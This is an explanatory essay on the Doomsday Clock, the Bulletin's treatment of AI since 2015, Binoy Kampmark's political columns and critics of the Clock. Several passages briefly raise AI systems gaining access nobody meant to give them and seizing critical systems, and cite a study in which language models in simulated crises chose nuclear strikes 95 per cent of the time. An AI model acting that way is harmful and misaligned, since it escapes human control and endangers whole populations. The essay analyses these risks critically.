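# Binoy Kampmark on the Doomsday Clock and AI as an existential threat

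## Who Binoy Kampmark is and how AI came onto the Doomsday Clock

Binoy Kampmark is an academic at RMIT University in Melbourne who also writes for a general readership on war, diplomacy and politics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (the Bulletin), a US organisation and magazine, has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close it judges humanity to be to a catastrophe of its own making, represented by midnight. The Bulletin's founders in 1945 included scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. At first the Bulletin considered only nuclear weapons when setting the Clock. It added climate change in 2007 and artificial intelligence (AI) later. In January 2026 it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before.

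In November 2026, RMIT University's staff profile *Binoy Kampmark* listed him in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, where he teaches in a degree on legal and dispute studies. The profile's heading calls him a Lecturer, but its text calls him a Senior Lecturer. He works on the institution of war, diplomacy, terrorism, international law and twentieth-century history. The university does not list AI among his fields. He was earlier a Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2022). He publishes refereed articles and writes regularly for The Conversation, Eureka Street, the American site CounterPunch and Scoop in New Zealand. RMIT named him its Academic Media Star of the Year every year from 2010 to 2013.

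### Who sets the Clock, and how

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board (the Board), a panel of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, sets the Clock. It first consults a separate Board of Sponsors, which currently includes eight Nobel laureates. The Board explains each setting in a Clock statement, most recently the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). According to the biographies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), the Board's chair, Daniel Holz, is a physicist at the University of Chicago who works on gravitational waves and directs a laboratory on existential risk. The other members included a climate modeller, a biodefence specialist, a scholar of cyber policy, a retired air force general and several experts on nuclear arms.

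This panel did not always decide when to move the clock. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' own history, credits every move before 1973 to the editor Eugene Rabinowitch, who consulted colleagues first. When he died, the Bulletin's board of directors took over. Physics World dates the role of the Science and Security Board from 1973 as well, but the directors seem to have kept the final decision for much longer. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Doomsday Clock Moves 1 Minute Closer To Midnight* (2015), an account of the January 2012 move, describes the Science and Security Board reviewing the evidence and the directors deciding. By January 2014 the panel was making the decision itself.

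Midnight on the Doomsday Clock represents people destroying "our civilization with dangerous technologies of our own making", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' definition, quoted in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* in January 2016. An asteroid strike would not count, and humanity would not have to go extinct. An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, and the Board relies on the second part of this definition. In the Bulletin's *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the Board said it called nuclear weapons and climate change existential because they "threaten the very existence of civilization".

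John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told Scientific American that the organisation's policy is not to reveal exactly how the Board sets the time, and that no equation produces it. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, a 2022 interview, that the time is a judgement on "whether humanity is safer or at greater risk compared to prior years". The data behind that judgement include the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the acidity of the oceans and the rate of sea-level rise, according to a Bulletin Q&A that Middle East Transparent reposted. In the Q&A, the Bulletin compares itself to a doctor who studies test results and then makes a diagnosis, and it denies that the Clock is a forecast.

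### From 420 seconds to 85

The Bulletin gave the Clock's time in minutes until 2020, when it first used seconds, as the University of Chicago noted that year. The table converts the main settings to seconds.

| Year | Seconds to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 420 | An artist places the hands by eye |
| 1949 | 180 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1953 | 120 | Both superpowers have tested hydrogen bombs |
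| 1991 | 1,020 | The Cold War ends; a US-Soviet treaty cuts strategic arsenals |
| 2018 | 120 | Nuclear danger dominates, with climate change and emerging technologies behind it |
| 2020 | 100 | Nuclear war and climate change, worsened by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 | Leaders fail to change course |
| 2026 | 85 | Major powers turn more aggressive and nationalistic; cooperation collapses |

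Martyl Langsdorf, who drew the magazine cover on which the Clock first appeared, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye". Every later setting is a move from that starting point, which was not based on any measurement. In 1991 the directors argued at length over how far back to move the hands, and the 17 minutes they chose lay outside the part of the dial shown in Langsdorf's design. The Walrus counted 24 moves up to 2022, 16 of them towards midnight. The three moves since then have also been towards midnight.

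The Bulletin offers no rule for turning seconds into probabilities, so the change from 1,020 seconds in 1991 to 85 in 2026 does not mean that catastrophe is twelve times as likely. Two made-up rules give very different results. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe, *p*, is inversely proportional to the seconds remaining, *s*, so that *p* = *k*/*s*. If the probability in 1991 was 1 per cent, *k* is 10.2, and the probability at 85 seconds is 12 per cent, a twelvefold rise. But the same rule gives an impossible 102 per cent at 10 seconds, so it cannot hold all the way to midnight. If *p* instead rises in a straight line over the last hour, so that *p* = 1 − *s*/3600, the probability is about 72 per cent in 1991 and about 98 per cent in 2026, a ratio of 1.36.

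Under both rules, 2026 is more dangerous than 1991, as it would be under any rule in which danger grows when the hands advance. Their results otherwise differ. The settings can therefore show which of two years is more dangerous, but not how many times more dangerous, which fits Bronson's description of what the Board is judging.

Even the order of the Clock's settings is unreliable over long periods. The Clock stood at 120 seconds in both 1953 and 2018, but in 1953 Rabinowitch was weighing the hydrogen bomb, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) covers nuclear risk, climate change and emerging technologies together. The meaning of a second also changes as the hands advance. When the Board moved the Clock from 90 to 89 seconds in 2025, a change of about 1 per cent in the time left, it asked the public to read the step as a sign of "extreme danger"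 because so little time remained. In the same statement, the Board wrote that delay makes disaster more probable, but it gave no figure for that probability.

### From the bomb to disruptive technologies

For six decades the Clock was formally about nuclear war, although the editors sometimes considered other dangers. In 1980 they cited resource crises and the spread of irrational conduct among states. By the Bulletin's account, its board decided in 2007 to also count climate change and rapid developments in the life sciences and other emerging technologies. Humans are responsible for all of these threats, and the Bulletin says its work rests on a belief that "because humans created them, we can control them". By that criterion almost any powerful technology is a candidate, and the board has to decide which ones people are failing to control.

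In 2012, as Carnegie Corporation of New York reported, the Bulletin still described the Clock's third subject as "emerging technologies in the life sciences", and it consulted outside advisers in nuclear weapons, nuclear energy, climate change and biosecurity.

Two years later, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014), the Board warned about machines but did not name AI. It described a range of dangers "from cyber weapons to killer robots" and warned that people might program sophisticated robots to hunt and kill. It linked these fears to the growth of computing power, which it said had increased a billion-fold between 1965 and 2008, and to a broader concern that technology was advancing faster than society's capacity to understand or control it.

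AI came onto the Doomsday Clock in January 2015, in a single sentence near the end of a long statement, *Three Minutes and Counting* (Eden, Rosner and colleagues, 2015), after a passage on cyber-attacks. The Board wrote that advances in AI had led "a number of prominent individuals" to worry about human command and control in the field over the coming decades. This worry was about whether people could keep AI under control at all, with no mention of nuclear weapons, and the Board reported it without adopting it. The Board itself asked governments to create institutions to look into potentially catastrophic misuses of new technologies early in their development.

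In its own statement a year later, in 2016, the Board turned to a different concern. It listed AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", alongside biotechnology and cyber as a field that could create risk on a global scale. Nuclear weapons and climate change remained the "two most pressing existential threats". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019) classed AI as a disruptive technology, the Bulletin's term for a new technology that could cause or worsen a catastrophe. The particular fear was again a weapon, one that makes "kill" decisions without human supervision.

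The 2019 statement also gave much more space to another danger, organised lying on the internet. The Board argued that information warfare worsens the threats from nuclear weapons and climate change because societies need shared facts to deal with them. In 2020 it called this a threat multiplier, meaning something that makes another danger more likely or more severe, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe alone. When chatbots arrived later, the Board applied the same idea to them.

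### What the Board wrote about AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026

AI appeared in a section heading in January 2024, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024). Advances in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, prompted this. The Board noted that some respected experts now feared that further progress posed an existential risk. It called the point "highly contested" and reported that other experts thought the risk speculative and a distraction from harms already under way.

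The Board then argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to some device that acts on the world. If ChatGPT were connected to a nuclear launch button, humanity would face an existential threat, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The Board concluded that what could prove fatal is a bad human decision to put AI in charge of an important physical system. It is right that a program needs such a link to do physical harm, and it is useful to ask what the link would be in any scenario. But the Board assumed that people make the connection. Those who fear AI in its own right worry about systems that gain access nobody meant to give them, and the launch-button example doesn't address that case.

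In 2025 the Board adopted the phrase "highly speculative", which had been the sceptics' the year before, to describe the idea that generative AI might be "an existential threat on its own". In the same sentence it added that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would increase with each generation of models. It also widened the argument about AI's links to the physical world to include "decisions that humans make about that world" as well as devices. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because it means that an AI system that only advises or persuades people could still cause physical harm.

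The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) drops the argument about physical links and the verdict on existential risk. It mentions only a public debate about "potential risks", which it traces to the growing sophistication of language models and doubts about their accuracy. Yet in its main statement of the same day, the Board listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology "and other apocalyptic dangers", and went on to call these dangers existential risks. Taken literally, this raises AI to an existential risk, but the wording is loose, because the Board described no way in which AI alone would end civilisation. The Board was more exact about other matters in the same document. It called mirror life (synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules, which natural defences might not stop)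 a potentially existential threat, and wrote that rising autocracy is "not in itself an existential threat".

In its 2024 statement, the Board mentioned military uses of AI in intelligence, surveillance and training, and singled out lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention. It noted American plans to field thousands of non-nuclear autonomous weapon systems. In 2025 it cited reports of AI being used for weapons targeting in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza. In 2026 it cited no specific cases and wrote that the United States, Russia and China were building AI into all parts of their defence sectors. It also began sorting the uses by danger, treating logistics and planning as relatively benign and decisions to employ weapons as the problem.

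The Board used nuclear decisions as a metaphor in 2024, but from 2025 it treated them as a policy question about nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and machines through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The 2025 statement cites public statements that Russia plans to bring AI into its system. It also cites the head of US Strategic Command, who promised that a human would always make the final decision but could conceive of AI in the systems that support it. In 2026 the Board repeated the American remark almost word for word and added that a human in the loop may not be enough if that human depends too heavily on a "black-box" system, whose workings nobody can inspect. This is the best-developed part of the Board's case because it identifies a mechanism. An officer who has minutes to decide and cannot check the machine's interpretation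 of radar data has only formal control. The Board also called on Washington, Moscow and Beijing to discuss guidelines for military AI, above all in nuclear command and control.

The Board's argument about disinformation has stayed the same, but its confidence has risen. In both 2024 and 2025 it wrote that AI-driven corruption of public information "may be an important factor" in keeping the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In 2026 it wrote that this corruption "will likely remain an important obstacle". Deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, "could have" consequential effects in the 2025 text and "will have" them in the 2026 text unless controls are introduced. The 2026 section adds a new example, AI-generated videos, shared by the US president, about a fictitious medical device. It cites no study of how far such material has changed what governments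 do about any of the three dangers, so the firmer wording rests on the Board's judgement.

The Board's concern about AI grew most in biology. In the AI section of its 2024 statement, it mentioned biotechnology only as a field in which states might agree on rules. In 2025 it wrote that rapid advances in AI had raised the risk of terrorists or states designing biological weapons "for which countermeasures do not exist". In 2026 it included AI-aided design of pathogens among the developments in the life sciences that it considered potentially catastrophic, and asked governments to cooperate against it. The Board was more certain in some parts of the 2026 document than in others. In the main statement it described the accelerating evolution of AI as posing this threat, but in the section on disruptive technologies it attributed the concern to "some researchers".

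The Board's statements on regulation grew more pessimistic over the same period. In 2024 and 2025 it welcomed the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order as first steps. In 2026 it noted that the Trump administration had revoked the order and that Washington and industry lobbyists were putting pressure on the European law.

Across the three years, the Board has mostly treated AI as something that makes other threats worse, though it reserves the phrase "threat multiplier" for disinformation. In its account, AI makes a nuclear mistake more likely, an engineered pathogen easier to design and a common response harder to organise. The Board presented the possibility that AI might itself be a catastrophe as a dispute among other people in 2024 and as speculation in 2025, and mentioned it only as a word in a list in 2026.

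Nobody outside the Board can tell how many seconds any of this accounts for. The Board left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2024, when AI first appeared in the heading, and it did not specify how much each danger contributed to the Clock's movement in 2025 or 2026. Its account of the four seconds lost in 2026 starts with the conduct of Russia, China and the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the nuclear section of the same statement, mentions AI once, in a list of races between the great powers that also includes a settlement on the moon.

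## What Kampmark says about the Clock and where he places AI

This account is not based on any column by Kampmark about the Doomsday Clock or AI, so it cannot establish whether he accepts the Board's settings or thinks AI belongs beside nuclear war and climate change. He may well have written about both. The 94th page of his Scoop archive lists 20 columns from 30 May to 29 June 2017. At 20 to a page, that implies about 1,860 newer ones on that site alone. *Binoy's recent articles*, his author page on the Australian policy site Pearls and Irritations, lists 49 more, apparently from late 2021 to September 2022. That period includes the Board's announcement of January 2022, but none of the 49 headlines refers to it. The closest in wording, "Scott Morrison awaits the apocalypse", belongs to a column about a defeated Australian prime minister's state of mind.

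Kampmark's headlines and the summaries beneath them, some of which editors may have written, suggest that he mostly blames governments for war and climate change, especially those in Washington and Canberra. In June 2017 he called President Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement "graceless if direct". When President Biden said in Tokyo in 2022 that he was willing to defend Taiwan by force, Kampmark asked whether this was "just another case of bumbling poor judgment". The summary of a column on the war in Ukraine calls the country "a pawn in the US struggle against Russia".

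His column on hypersonic missiles comes closest to the Board's concern with arms races. In it he attacks plans to develop the missiles under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, as an "idiotic, servile venture". According to the summary, he also opposes them because Australian territory and facilities will become more attractive targets. This argument concerns the danger to one country from joining an ally's weapons programme, and it could hold even if the wider arms race did not threaten civilisation.

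Another column, under a headline about Australia's "$3.5 billion tank folly", links military spending to climate change. The summary notes that the country's previous tanks never saw combat, then adds sarcastically that it is "better to feed the US military machine than act on global warming". The complaint presents tanks and climate policy as competing government priorities, but it does not compare the danger of war with the danger of a warming planet, a comparison that anyone setting the Doomsday Clock has to make.

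Kampmark's two most relevant columns on technology are about surveillance in Australia. One criticises large retailers for using facial recognition, which usually relies on AI, without their customers' knowledge. He was unimpressed by the companies' "meek assurance" that they would pause its use. The other criticises the government for promising more than its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, could do. He wrote that the app had identified only two positive cases during the pandemic and had "failed, in every sense of the term, to work".

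Neither complaint shows what he thinks of AI as an existential threat. A writer who distrusts technology companies might dismiss warnings about human extinction as a distraction from what those companies already do, or might fear what they would do with a much more powerful system. His criticism of governments also fits the Board's view that AI makes nuclear war more likely, since governments decide whether to put AI into nuclear command and control.

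## The dispute over putting AI, nuclear war and climate change on one clock

Other writers have criticised the Clock directly, and their complaints often conflict. Some want it to cover fewer dangers, and others want it to cover more. Some find it too alarming, while peace campaigners complained in 2025 that it had not moved far enough.

### Alarm, method and politics

James Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, objects that the Clock has no formal method or peer review and that its warning never eases. The hands have never stood earlier than 17 minutes to midnight, which he compares to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison is close, since 17 minutes to midnight is about 98 per cent of the way round a twelve-hour dial. The Bulletin replies that people should look at the change from the year before, which addresses his objection to the scale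 but leaves the method secret.

The Bulletin itself has published a similar complaint. Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, describes coaching a team of Stanford undergraduates who spent hours in its archives and could not work out how the Board converted events into seconds. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, said the Board seemed to have thought carefully and then "put a number for the vibe", and she wanted a published rubric. Bronson had told the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had attacked the Clock, to familiarise himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind it, as these students had tried to do.

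Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* defends the vagueness on the grounds that probabilities for such events would rest on guesses about the politics of several countries. That is a good reason to leave out probabilities, but it doesn't justify withholding how much each danger contributed to a four-second move, which the Board could publish without them.

William Finlator argued in UnHerd in January 2024 that the Clock inflates threats. The Bulletin moved the hands forward after India's nuclear tests in 1998, yet India has kept a limited arsenal. It moved them again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, citing the risk that extremists would get nuclear weapons, but they did not get any. However, a danger can be real even if the disaster never happens. If the risk of catastrophe were, hypothetically, 1 per cent a year, there would be a 78 per cent chance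 of 25 years without one.

In *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor* (Salon, 2023), the philosopher Émile Torres answers the charge of scaremongering by pointing to near misses. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the United States. Three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Such cases show that the danger was real, but not that the Board has chosen the right number of seconds.

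Roger Harris (2022), in *With Its Doomsday Clock at 100 Seconds to Midnight*, accuses the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of siding with US policy. His main evidence is a February 2022 Bulletin article recommending sanctions to devastate Russia's energy exports. He adds that the article ignored Russian proposals such as a ban on deploying nuclear weapons abroad, and that the Bulletin's governing board had hardly any scientists. Harris is criticising the magazine and its governing board, but the Science and Security Board sets the Clock. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin criticised American plans for missile interceptors in space and asked Congress to repudiate President Trump's "war on renewable energy".

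Critics on the right make the opposite charge. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* complains that the Board blamed Washington over New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and credited Russia with supporting an extension. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) calls the latest setting a political performance. In the Q&A that Middle East Transparent reposted, the Bulletin replies that ensuring human survival "is not a political agenda". That aim may be above party politics, but asking Congress to reverse a president's energy policy is not. Attacks from both sides also do not prove that the Board is neutral.

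In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Michael Rühle (2017), a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, gives a better example of advocacy than either side does. He says the Clock's keepers once moved the hands back because they expected President Obama to achieve great things on disarmament. If so, they rewarded a policy before it had reduced any danger.

### Whether one scale can hold all three dangers

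Rühle also objects to the Clock's wider scope. He questions whether a cyber-attack is on a par with nuclear war and whether climate change signals the end of mankind, and he thinks that putting all of these into one "apocalypse-basket" muddles the Clock's message.

In *Why the Doomsday Clock still underestimates the risk of civilisational collapse* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), the Australian science writer Julian Cribb says the Board left at least seven catastrophic threats out of the Clock, including toxic chemicals, failing water and food supplies, dying oceans, extinctions and population growth. His best argument is that if midnight means people destroying civilisation with their own technologies, a collapse of farming through poisoned and eroded soil should count as much as a collapse through warming. But his list counts forest loss and the water crisis more than once, because it also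 includes the breach of seven of the Earth's nine "safety boundaries", which cover both.

Peace campaigners would rather focus on nuclear weapons again. An article in Common Dreams (2025) calls the one-second move of January 2025 misleading because the Board's own statement about Ukraine, the Middle East and growing arsenals was so dire. It promotes the Peace Clock, created by the anti-war group CODEPINK. The clock's six steps for the US government start with a ban on weapons in space and the return of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and end with the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Anyone could check whether a government had taken one of these steps, but nobody can check a one-second move of the Doomsday Clock in the same way. The Board also lists actions in its statements, including restraint on missile defence, but they do not appear on the dial. The Peace Clock's weakness is that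 it could show steady progress while the climate or AI became more dangerous.

A single scale also needs a time period, which the Clock does not specify. Suppose, using invented figures, that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, while warming has no chance of causing one for 50 years and a 2 per cent chance every year after that. Over a century, the chances are almost equal, at 63 per cent for war and 64 per cent for warming. Over the next ten years, they are about 10 per cent for war and zero for warming. How much a slow danger should move the hands therefore depends on how far ahead the Board is looking.

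Midnight would also mean something different for each danger. Torres explains how a nuclear war could starve people far from any explosion. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and crops would fail without sunlight. Torres cites an estimate of 5 billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, but considers climate change unlikely to cause complete extinction. In a feature quoted in the forum post *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?* (2023), the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert suggests that a climate doomsday might be warming that makes the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity. According to the feature, the world is not on track for anything near that. The Board has described no such point for AI.

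A single clock is easier to defend if it measures something the dangers share. In its 2026 statement, the Board blames all of them on a failure of leadership and the collapse of international cooperation, much as Kampmark blames one government for both its tanks and its climate policy. One scale might roughly show how well governments control dangerous technology, but not the chances of three different kinds of catastrophe. The Board, however, presents the Clock as showing how near catastrophe is.

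The Board could test its claim by asking each member to estimate the probability of each danger separately, for a stated period and level of harm, and publishing the range of estimates. One scale would be defensible if the combined estimates rose when the clock moved closer to midnight and fell when it moved back. If members who agreed on 85 seconds disagreed widely about AI, readers could not learn of that dispute from the single number.

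### Whether AI threatens humanity directly

The Board has mostly treated AI as something that worsens other dangers. Peter W. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, agrees but argues that researchers have focused on the wrong scenario. He cites a King's College London study in which language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The study examines what models do once someone has given them the decision. Singer thinks nobody will, because political leaders do not hand over the most important choice of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

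Singer thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. It drives an arms race in which falling behind looks fatal, and it makes an enemy's strength harder to judge. It also helps steer hypersonic missiles around defences, which can cut the time for deciding on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The Critic's *Doomsday is not a day of the week* called the Board's pairing of AI with disinformation a "strange semantic coupling", but Singer's example of leaders in two nuclear-armed countries makes the pairing easier to understand.

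Singer is confident that governments will keep machines away from the launch decision, but at least one government was willing to automate a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford (2026) points to Perimeter, a Soviet system apparently designed to fire the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the General Staff was lost. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, believes Russia still operates it. Singer may still be right that no machine will start a nuclear war, because Perimeter would retaliate in one that had already begun.

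In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford and Singer both think this was easy to agree on because neither leader wanted to give up that decision. The agreement covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states and only the final decision to use the weapons. A president could keep to it while relying on AI to detect an attack, interpret the warning and draw up the options.

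In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) worries about errors in those earlier steps. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with so few, knew that the system was new, and judged correctly that the alarm was false. In 2003 the American Patriot system shot down several friendly aircraft even though it had human operators. Neither case involved a modern neural network, but both show how much depends on the operator having a reason to doubt the machine. An officer whose AI system had been right for years might have no such reason, and Messmer notes that there is little data from real nuclear crises to train such a system on.

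She also thinks AI could reduce the danger by detecting attacks sooner and giving leaders more time. Ford similarly says that an American president with minutes to respond has only a few prepared strikes to choose from, and that AI might help work out a more limited one. Both benefits depend on the system being right in a situation new to it.

Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war. Software that picks targets to win a battle quickly might choose a command post that also controls nuclear missiles. The enemy could mistake its destruction for the start of a nuclear attack and fire its missiles before losing more. This could happen without any AI in nuclear command and control, and without breaching the Biden–Xi understanding. Speed makes a targeting mistake harder to catch. Ford cites a report that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system lets an operator approve 80 targets an hour,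 or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

In the Iran war of 2026, both sides used AI to find and track targets. Singer says US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and he sees no link between this use of AI and the fear of machines choosing nuclear war. The war supports his account of what armed forces want AI for, but it does not show how carefully officers checked each target. Ford mentions a press account of Maven operators accepting the software's conclusions in rapid succession, but says he cannot judge such concerns from the outside. The war also could not fully test Ford's own fear, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to lose.

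Singer's argument covers only what leaders would hand over to a machine. Like the Board's launch-button example, it leaves out the possibility that an AI system could break into a weapons network without any leader's consent. Ford's and Messmer's examples are all systems that armed forces installed on purpose, so they do not settle whether AI could be dangerous in its own right.

Kampmark's tendency to blame governments would fit Singer's argument, but his columns on technology do not address it. To test the indirect danger, armed forces could run exercises in which officers receive false alarms with and without AI advice, and count how many they catch. To test the direct danger, researchers would need to find out whether AI agents can seize critical systems and hold them against skilled defenders.

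### Whether the warning changes policy

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's first keeper of the Clock, wanted "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality", as Salon quotes him. Tom Vaughan, a scholar of nuclear politics, believes the fear does harm. In Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), he argued that a countdown encourages despair, and that people who believe their country is under threat may come to accept a pre-emptive attack. In *The Doomsday Clock Robs Us of Political Agency. Apocalypse Is Not Inevitable* (2020), he added that all clocks reach midnight eventually, so the image hides the people responsible. He wanted the public to hold those people to account, including any who would use AI to subjugate everyone else. Kampmark's columns name the governments and companies he blames, which is closer to Vaughan's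 approach than to a countdown.

Mecklin (2019), the Clock's editor, instead described its story as a hopeful one in which Armageddon could happen but human work keeps putting it off. The hands have moved back several times, which supports his view. But the public may not take the same message from a dial at 85 seconds to midnight, and neither Mecklin nor Vaughan offers a study of how people react.

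The other evidence is thin, and none of it shows what governments would have done without the Clock. Torres observes that the Clock has not inspired large protests, though the Kremlin reacted with alarm in 2023 and blamed the United States and NATO. Vaidyanathan reports that images of floods can make climate change more prominent in people's minds but leave them less convinced that they can do anything about it. He also mentions an arms control expert who had to write to people with suicidal thoughts about nuclear war. In 2026 the Board wrote that the major powers had not heeded its warning of the year before.

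Comparing the Clock's settings with later policy would not help much, because the hands follow events, as they did in 1991. Vaidyanathan asks the Bulletin to study the Clock's effect on the public, which an experiment could do. Researchers could show some people the Clock, others only the Board's list of actions, and a third group neither, then check months later who had contacted a representative or joined a campaign. Asking participants whether they support a first strike would also test Vaughan's more serious charge. To show an effect on leaders, historians would need records of decisions in which the Clock, or the argument behind it, changed someone's mind.
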